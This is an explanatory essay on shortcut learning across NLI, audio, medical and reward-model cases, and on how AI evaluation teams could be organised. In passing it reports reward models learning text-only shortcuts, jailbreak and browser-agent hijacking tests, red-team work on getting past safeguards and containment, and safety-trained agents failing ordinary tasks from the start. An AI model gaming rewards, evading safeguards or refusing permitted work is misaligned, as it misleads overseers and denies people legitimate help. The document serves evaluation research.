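In natural language inference, a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and must decide whether the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, possibly true, or definitely false. By 2018 the best models were right about 86% of the time on SNLI, a large collection of such sentence pairs.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% right, when it should have done little better than the 34.3% from always choosing the most common answer.

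The clues came from how crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. They saw a premise and had to invent one hypothesis of each kind. To contradict the premise, they often added a word such as "nobody" or "never". For a hypothesis that had to be true, they tended to replace specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have encouraged this, because their example turned two dogs running through a field into animals outdoors.

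Gururangan and colleagues found such words by their pointwise mutual information with each answer:

PMI(word, answer) = log [p(word, answer) / (p(word) × p(answer))].

Suppose a word appears in 1% of hypotheses and a third of all hypotheses are contradictions. If the two were unrelated, 0.33% of hypotheses would be contradictions containing the word. If the actual figure is 0.8%, the PMI is log 2.4, or about 0.88, and the word is a useful clue.

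They then split the test questions by whether the hypothesis-only classifier had answered them correctly. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the questions the classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. The other two fell to 69.4% and 71.3% on the questions the classifier got wrong.

These drops may overstate how much the models depend on clues, because in many of the harder questions the clues probably point to the wrong answer, which is worse for a model than having no clues. All three models also stayed far above chance, so they must have made some use of the premise.

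### Voices, symptoms and silence

By July 2022, 93 published papers had reported that AI could detect COVID-19 from the sound of a person's voice, breathing or cough, and 44 of them gave performance scores above 0.90. *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2022) tested this on recordings from 67,842 people in England with known test results. The best model at first seemed to work, with an AUC of 0.846 on a spoken sentence and 0.809 on three coughs.

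The model had mostly learned to recognise people with symptoms. Most participants came through a national testing programme that people used because they felt ill, so 96% of the infected participants had symptoms, compared with 27% of the uninfected. Asking participants whether they had symptoms would therefore give an AUC of (0.96 + 0.73)/2, or about 0.85, without any recording. In a general population where 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people have symptoms, the same question would give only about 0.73.

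Coppock and colleagues had suspected this and planned a test in advance. They matched 907 infected participants with 907 uninfected ones of the same gender, age band, recruitment route and symptoms. The table compares three models on the spoken sentence, each trained once and then tested on both unmatched and matched people. (The 0.846 came from a different, random split of the data.)

| Model | AUC, unmatched | AUC, matched |
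|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on 6,373 hand-designed sound features | 0.732 | 0.596 |
| Convolutional network | 0.776 | 0.623 |
| Transformer with self-supervised pretraining | 0.800 | 0.619 |

The transformer's AUC on three coughs fell from 0.750 to 0.577. Training it on matched people raised its AUC on the sentence only to 0.635, so the recordings may contain little else to learn. Some of the remaining performance may come from differences that nobody documented, such as background noise.

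Fake-speech detectors learned a simpler shortcut, the length of the silence around the speech. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, noticed that real recordings in a standard dataset began and ended with longer silences than the fakes, because speech synthesisers usually produce none. They trained a small network on only the length of the opening silence, and its equal error rate was 15.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where a detector misses fakes as often as it flags real speech.

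The error rate of RawNet2, an established detector, rose from 3.6% to 15.5% when Müller and colleagues trained it without the silences. Another network had an error rate of about 7% to 8% with silences, 27% when they trimmed both the training and the test recordings, and 35% when they trimmed only the test recordings. The last rate was the highest because the network had no chance to learn other clues. Müller and colleagues regard the length of a silence as a shortcut but its sound as a fair clue, because real silence contains faint background noise that a synthesiser may fail to imitate.

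### Asthma and the risk of dying

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a method that produced readable rules had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A model that used this pattern to send them home would have put them in danger. The researchers decided not to use the neural networks, which had presumably learned the same pattern, because nobody could tell what else they had learned.

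Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a model that people can inspect. It adds up a separate term for each column and for some pairs of columns:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

It was the most accurate of the five methods compared, and it had also learned the asthma pattern. A doctor can see this pattern in a graph of the asthma term and correct it. In an invented example, a patient has log-odds of −2.2, a 10% risk, before the asthma term is added. An asthma term of −0.4 lowers the risk to 7%. If the doctor changes the term to +0.4, the risk is 14% instead.

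The graphs showed other suspicious patterns. A history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because those patients got care sooner. A missing result for one blood test lowered it too, probably because doctors hadn't ordered the test for patients who looked well.

Caruana and colleagues give no accuracy figure for a corrected model, and such a figure couldn't have measured the benefit of the correction. The asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care, so a model scores better on the test if it rates them as low risk. Caruana (2022) adds that the uncorrected model suits a health insurer predicting what will happen under current care, but not a doctor choosing a treatment. Testing at another hospital wouldn't expose the problem either if that hospital also gave asthma patients extra care.

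### A reward model that relied on text

Developers often train chatbots on a reward model's scores, so if the reward model has learned a shortcut, the chatbot earns rewards for following it. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, studied reward models that score answers to questions about images. Each learned from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, by minimising

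−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)),

where *r* is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability.

The models picked the preferred answer 91.4% of the time on data like their training data, but only 68.1% of the time on data from other collections. To find out why, Li and colleagues trained copies without the images. On data like their training data, these copies were only 1.2 percentage points less accurate, so the text alone was nearly enough to identify the preferred answer.

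The rejected answers in one dataset were correct answers with false details inserted, so a model could learn the shortcut of penalising extra description without checking it against the picture. A model trained on this data scored 100% on the dataset's own test set but 47.8%, worse than guessing, on another.

The correction trains a text-only copy alongside the full model and gives each training pair the weight

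L_text / (L_text + L_full),

where each *L* is that model's loss on the pair. If the text-only copy has a loss of 2.0 and the full model 0.5, the weight is 0.8. If the losses are 0.1 and 0.4, it is 0.2. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the text alone doesn't settle. Accuracy on unfamiliar data rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar data fell only to 90.2%.

Li and colleagues used the reward models to choose the best of 64 answers from a vision-language model, but didn't train a chatbot on these rewards. On one benchmark, the vision-language model scored 43.4 without any selection, 39.9 when a standard reward model chose the answers, and 44.5 when the corrected version chose them.

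### Shortcuts in current language models

Language models now write much of the data that crowdworkers used to write, but the data still contains clues that give away the answer. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers could predict the answer from model-written hypotheses alone. A classifier trained on one model's hypotheses also did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI's, which crowdworkers wrote, so the models seem to share writing patterns that differ from people's.

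Whether current models use such clues is harder to establish than it was in 2018. A model may answer an old test question correctly because it saw the question during training. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tries to separate the two explanations, partly with newly written questions, but its checks for memorisation are incomplete because most developers don't release their training data.

Unfamiliar tasks give some evidence of shortcuts. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which language models doing arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols fell back on learned associations instead of reasoning abstractly.

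Safety training can create shortcuts. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes earlier work that found that models trained to resist attacks reacted to a passage's position, subject or trigger words. The paper's own study of AI agents with such training found that some failed at ordinary tasks from the first step, before receiving any outside material that could contain an attack.

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) offers a remedy for shortcuts that doesn't require retraining. A second model rewrites the input so that the shortcut feature changes, and the method averages the original model's answers over the versions. It performed nearly as well as models fine-tuned on data without the shortcut. However, someone must already know what the shortcut is, and the best weights for the average depend on training data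 that users usually can't see.

### Cause and form

The causes of these shortcuts have little to do with modality. The problem Zech and colleagues found came from pooling hospitals with different disease rates, and a table with a column for the hospital would have had it too. Their baseline with an AUC of 0.861 was in effect such a table, with only that column. The asthma problem came from treatment, and Zech and colleagues point out an equivalent in images: X-rays of collapsed lungs often show the tube used to treat them. A network that relies on the tube could miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

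Different training methods also led to the same shortcuts. The COVID-19 transformer still learned shortcuts after self-supervised pretraining, and the asthma pattern appeared in readable rules, in logistic regression, and in Caruana and colleagues' model. A bias toward simple features may have contributed, but any method that rewards accuracy on those records would tend to learn the asthma pattern. Changing what the training rewarded did help, as with the reweighted reward models.

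A shortcut's form depends on modality and affects how researchers can find it. Table columns have names, so an expert can look for effects that make no medical sense. In text, researchers can list and count words. *UNMASK* (2026) automates this by having a language model propose surface patterns as true-or-false tests, then editing texts to see whether each pattern changes a classifier's answer.

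Pixels and sound waves have no such labels. For audio, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes tests that make changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as slightly adjusting the tone of a music recording, and check whether they do. For images, researchers use heatmaps of the regions that influenced a decision, or remove bands of fine or coarse detail. Heatmaps work better when the shortcut is in one place, like the metal token, than when it is spread across the image.

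In every modality, researchers can test for shortcuts by withholding the information that the task requires and seeing whether the model still succeeds. Gururangan and colleagues withheld the premise, and Li and colleagues withheld the image. Investigators tested Clever Hans in much the same way. He was a horse that seemed to understand questions until he could no longer see the questioner's face. A person usually still has to decide which information the task requires.

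### Why cases give no rates

Researchers publish audits like these because the results are striking, and a model that uses the right features rarely becomes a famous example. Three of the five main cases also come from medicine, where records of symptoms and hospitals make it easier to check for confounders. Even the 93 papers on COVID-19 audio don't show how often models rely on shortcuts, because Coppock and colleagues didn't audit each paper's model.

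Counting published cases by modality would also be misleading. Suppose researchers audit 1,000 image models, of which 5% use a serious shortcut, and 100 audio models, of which 20% do. They would find 50 cases in images and 20 in audio, even though the problem is four times as common in audio models. Some shortcuts are also easier to detect than others. An odd rule about asthma, for example, is easier to notice than a faint pattern across an X-ray. To estimate rates, researchers would have to audit randomly chosen models within each modality and training paradigm and publish all the results, including those for models without shortcuts.

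## How evaluators divide their expertise, and how they might

The audits drew on two kinds of knowledge. Testers can withhold information from a model whatever the data, in almost every case, but only someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma could see why the asthma pattern was dangerous. An organisation that tests many models has to decide how to group people with these different skills. Most of the main evaluators group their work by type of failure or harm, and few group it by modality.

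### Current practice

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They first separate predictive systems, such as credit models, from generative ones, such as chatbots. Attackers of either type may want to make the system unavailable, make it produce wrong outputs or extract private information. The scheme adds a fourth goal for generative systems, misuse, which includes jailbreaks. It therefore divides attacks mainly by the kind of failure and the stage of training or use. Vassilev and colleagues describe their scheme for predictive systems as independent of modality, and list images, text, audio, video, cybersecurity data and tables only as settings in which attacks have occurred.

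The taxonomy leaves out flaws that cause errors without an attacker. An evaluator who hired only to cover its categories would have nobody to look for the hospital shortcut in X-ray models or for a credit model's losses after a local employer closes.

Peláez-González and colleagues sort jailbreaks first by the weakness that training left behind, with an extra category for attacks that combine several weaknesses, and then by input modality.

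Government institutes that test the most advanced models divide their work mainly by domain of harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science (science that also has harmful uses), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The institute also does general research on how to measure models and draw out their full abilities. It had built more than 80 automated cyber tests, but such tests often miss the upper limit of what a model can do, so mixed teams of cyber and AI experts also probe models by hand.

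The AI Security Institute's Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in models and their safeguards, divides its work by type of failure instead. The institute's recruitment notice, *Expression of Interest*, describes three sub-teams. One looks for models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend, one tries to get past safeguards against misuse, and one tests measures for containing a model that misbehaves. The sub-teams share methods and tools.

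Modality appears in the institute's agenda mostly as a gap to fill. At the time, its criminal-misuse tests used only text, for both input and output. The institute planned to add audio, images and video, for example to test whether a model could help a scammer impersonate someone.

The institute's US counterpart also works by domain of harm. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a web page about the centre, gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the risks it tests for. It also examines models from rival countries for backdoors. (The centre's name follows the federal government's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", a term that some experts call more aspirational than accurate, as Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reports.)

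NIST also runs a consortium of outside organisations, which it divides mostly by evaluation task. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, four of the six task groups work on draft standards, annotation, measurement methods and documentation. The other two cover the limitations of generative AI and chemical and biological security.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, uses modality more explicitly. *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* describes its AILuminate tests, which cover 12 categories of hazard. Plain harmful requests and jailbreaks have separate tests, and the jailbreak tests come in two versions, text alone and text with an image. MLCommons thus divides its tests by domain of harm, type of failure and modality. Most of the test material is text, with 59,624 prompts and 477 images. Its staffing is also mixed, and its *AI Risk & Reliability*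 page lists workstreams for agents, multimodal systems, security, and scaling and analytics.

For both versions of the jailbreak test, MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* uses the same measure:

resilience gap = safety on plain requests − safety under jailbreaks.

None of the 39 models that MLCommons tested did as well under attack as on plain requests. But the size of this gap is hard to compare across modalities, because the plain requests for text and for images come from different benchmarks. In a hypothetical example, a text model falls from 95% safe to 75% under attack, and a vision-language model falls from 75% to 60%. The vision-language model has the smaller gap but is less safe in both conditions, and it may have started lower only because its plain requests were harder. The gap is more useful for comparing models that take the same inputs than for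 comparing modalities.

### Input types in model cards

Developers publish test results in model cards and system cards, which describe a model or a complete product. The figures VentureBeat took from Anthropic's May 2026 safety report cover one type of failure, the hijacking of browser agents, and break it down by model, reasoning setting and safeguards. A browser agent may read a page's text, a screenshot or both, so a single success rate can't show which of them carried the attack.

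One of the NIST consortium's task groups will produce standard templates for such cards. For each type of input and each common combination, the templates could ask for the rate of harmful answers with and without an attack, the refusal rate and, following Pan and colleagues, the share of inputs that the model understood. This list is an inference from the results on omni-models.

### Which steps carry over between modalities

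An evaluation usually starts with a threat model, a statement of who might make the system fail, what they can change and what they know. NIST's five dimensions provide a template for this in any modality, but filling it in takes knowledge of the setting. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 images of web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, made with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring rather than calculated pixel changes. A team that tested only calculated changes would not have been prepared for these attackers. For accidental failures, the equivalent step is to list what might change while the system is in use, such as a hospital buying a new scanner.

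The next step is to build test inputs, which takes a search method and a rule for which inputs are allowed. The same search method often works for different types of data, but each type needs its own rule. For example, attacks on images and on deep networks for tabular data both follow the model's gradient, but Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies of network security in which attacks designed for continuous data produced inputs that couldn't exist. A speech specialist would check that an altered recording still works when played through a loudspeaker across a room. A radiologist would check that a change to an X-ray hasn't changed the correct diagnosis, and a lender would know which columns of a loan application have to agree.

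Someone then has to judge the outputs. Correcting for a judge's errors takes only arithmetic, because the formula from Chouldechova and colleagues can be rearranged to give the true success rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose an automated judge reports a 30% attack success rate for both text and speech. On text it detects 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 10% of failures, so the true rate is (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 25%. On speech it works from a transcript and detects only 60% of real successes, with the same 10% of false alarms, so the true rate is 40%. People who can assess speech have to listen to a sample of recordings and label them to discover this difference.

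Judging a model's output on medical images requires radiologists. Loan decisions are harder to judge, because a bank never finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid.

Statistical methods carry over best. NIST summarises one of its reports, AI 800-3, as arguing that evaluations of language models are more valid when evaluators state which statistical model they are using. One assumption that such a model makes explicit is whether the test results are independent. If a test uses *m* versions of each request, and results on versions of the same request have a correlation of *r*, then *n* results are worth only

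n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. If ten voices read 100 harmful requests, there are 1,000 recordings. With r = 0.5, they are worth about 182 independent results. For an attack that succeeds 10% of the time, the 95% margin of error is then about 4.4 percentage points instead of 1.9. The formula also applies to several X-rays of one patient or several loans to one borrower, but the statistician needs to know which records belong together.

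Diagnosing why a model failed takes both kinds of knowledge. A generalist can withhold the image from a reward model, divide a loss of accuracy between X-shift and Y|X-shift, or check whether two safety scores agree only because the tests share a format. But to use these methods, the generalist needs candidate causes to test. It took some knowledge of the setting to suspect that language mattered in Puerto Rico, or that asthma patients survived because of intensive care.

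Finally, the team recommends a remedy and tests it. Adversarial training has helped with images, text and tables, so experience with it is useful in all three. Vassilev and colleagues warn that it may take too much computation for models with many types of input, because *m* types can be combined in 2^m − 1 ways. That is 7 combinations for text, images and audio, and 15 once video is added. Other remedies, such as adding a missing column to a table, need a domain expert.

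Testing a defence properly means trying to break it. Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who got past 13 published defences by designing attacks for each one. Designing such attacks probably depends more on understanding the defence than on the type of data.

### Three ways to organise a team

The main argument for organizing teams by modality is that unrealistic test inputs can reverse a result. For example, the CatBoost intrusion detector looked robust only against attacks that broke the rules of its tabular data. Modality specialists also know which alterations to try, and tests by Kumar and colleagues showed how much these alterations can matter.

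Teams divided by modality would duplicate work on failures that a model has in every modality. Omni-models inherit many failures from their language model, so a speech team could spend weeks rediscovering jailbreaks that a text team already knows. No team would be clearly responsible for requests that combine text, sound and images, which drew the most harmful responses from omni-models. Vassilev and colleagues point out that attackers can alter several types of input at once, so defences that consider only one at a time are unlikely to be robust.

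Organizing evaluation teams by type of failure would fit the evidence that causes and remedies often cross modalities. Models trained with different methods learned the same shortcuts from the same records, and in Ren and colleagues' comparison, the kind of test mattered far more than the modality. An expert in shortcuts could use much the same tests on models that work with X-rays, recordings or loan data.

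One version of this design organises teams by training stage, with separate experts in pretraining, fine-tuning and safety training. Vassilev and colleagues note that many products may depend on one pretrained model, and that different organisations often carry out different stages of development. A pretraining team could test the shared model once and pass its findings to everyone who evaluates a product built on that model. The attack-transfer results for speech recognisers support this approach, though those for tabular models are less clear. But a pretraining team would miss problems that arise later, such as false rows in a live database.

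A team that specialises in either failures or training stages may not notice that its inputs are impossible or that its labels are wrong. For example, a generalist who saw an attack succeed every time against the intrusion detector might report a disastrous weakness, unless someone pointed out that some of the altered rows couldn't exist.

With a shared core and specialists, one group would handle the evaluation steps that carry over between types of data, and people who know the data would handle the rest. Existing organisations already do parts of this. NIST combines application-specific work with broadly applicable measurement science, and the UK institute's cyber experts work alongside AI experts. The institute's chemical and biological team also recruits people with experience of machine-learning evaluation and robustness, according to its *Expression of Interest*. NIST also reports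 that an international network of government bodies has published common practices for automated evaluations, which would be of little use if every field needed its own methods.

This design can fail if the core doesn't know when to ask for help. A core that thinks of speech as text read aloud would test spoken jailbreaks but might not think of changing a recording's pitch. Specialists therefore need to help define the threat model at the start, as well as check the results. If a specialist group is small, losing one person can leave nobody who can judge the outputs.

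The evidence favours a shared core, but this is an inference from tests of models, not from a comparison of teams. Government institutes mix their specialists, which shows that the arrangement is practical but not that it finds more failures.

### Twelve evaluators and three systems

Suppose a team of twelve has twelve weeks, or 144 person-weeks, to test a voice assistant, a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, and a credit model. The last two are predictive systems, which get less attention than chatbots but are still common. GovCIO Media quotes Jesse Dunietz, who works on AI standards at NIST, as saying that in practice "everyone's still deploying predictive machine learning systems".

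The figures in this example are invented. Building general tools, such as attack searches, statistics code and shortcut tests, takes 20 person-weeks. Adapting existing tools to a new system takes 4. Work specific to one system takes 24, including 8 to learn about its data.

| Design | Staff | Person-weeks needed | Duplicated work | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By modality | 4 on speech, 4 on images, 4 on tables | 132 | General tools, built three times | Weaknesses that speech inherits from text |
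| By failure | 3 each on adversarial examples, shortcuts, distribution shift and jailbreaks | 160 | Learning about each system's data | Impossible inputs and wrong labels |
| Shared core | 6 in the core, 2 each for speech, imaging and credit | 104 | Little | Problems that the core doesn't recognise as needing a specialist |

The three modality teams each need 20 person-weeks for tools and 24 for specific work. That leaves 12 of the 144 person-weeks, which they could spend comparing their findings.

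The shared core builds the tools once and adapts them three times, for a total of 20 + 3 × 4 + 3 × 24 = 104 person-weeks. The failure teams need the same 104, plus time for extra rounds of learning about the data. The teams for adversarial examples, shortcuts and distribution shift each learn about all three systems, and the jailbreak team learns about the voice assistant, which makes ten rounds instead of three. The extra seven add 56 person-weeks and put the team over its limit. The jailbreak experts also have nothing to test in the X-ray and credit models.

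The six core members have 72 person-weeks available for 32 person-weeks of work, while each pair of specialists has 24 available for exactly 24 of work. If one specialist falls ill, the evaluation of their system will be late. Three core members and three specialists per system would suit the workload better, with 36 person-weeks for the 32 of shared work and 36 for the 24 of work specific to each system.

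The advantage of a shared core depends on how expensive the general tools are. Let *G* be the cost of building them, *A* the cost of adapting them to a system and *k* the number of systems. Modality teams spend kG on tools and a shared core spends G + kA, so the core is cheaper when

G > kA / (k − 1).

With three systems and *A* = 4, a shared core takes less work than modality teams if the tools take more than 6 person-weeks to build. If they take 5, modality teams would need 87 person-weeks in total and a shared core 89. An organisation that can download good tools, or that tests only one type of model, therefore has less reason to set up a core. With more systems, the 6-week threshold falls towards *A*.

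### Organising by domain of use

Each modality in the example has only one use, so the example can't show whether specialists should be experts in the modality or in the use. Some evidence suggests that the use matters more than modality or training. With ordinary training, the robustness of tabular models varied more between loans and malware than between network architectures. The pneumonia model with the asthma pattern suited an insurer but not a doctor, although its data and training were the same for both. Domains of use also differ from the domains of harm that government institutes work on, so a team that studies biological weapons would have no particular reason to examine a hospital's pneumonia model.

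The choice is clearer if the credit model is replaced with one that predicts deaths in intensive care from tabular data. A doctor could then help with two of the three systems, by judging which changes to an X-ray or a patient's record are realistic and which patterns come from treatment. Under the modality design, the imaging team and the tabular team would each need a doctor. An expert in tabular data would still know how to attack decision trees, but not which blood results can plausibly occur together.

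Domain experts can't replace the other specialists, though. Zech and colleagues exposed the hospital shortcut in X-rays partly with a baseline that ignored the images, which takes no medical training to build. A general-purpose voice assistant also has no single domain, since people may ask it about medicine, loans or explosives. Its weaknesses to altered speech would probably affect all of those subjects, although the harm from an answer would depend on the subject.

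The choice of specialists could therefore depend on how many purposes the model serves, though this too is an inference. For a model with one purpose, such as approving loans, the first specialist should know the domain. For a general-purpose model, the first specialists should know its types of input, and the team can bring in domain experts to judge answers on the most dangerous subjects.
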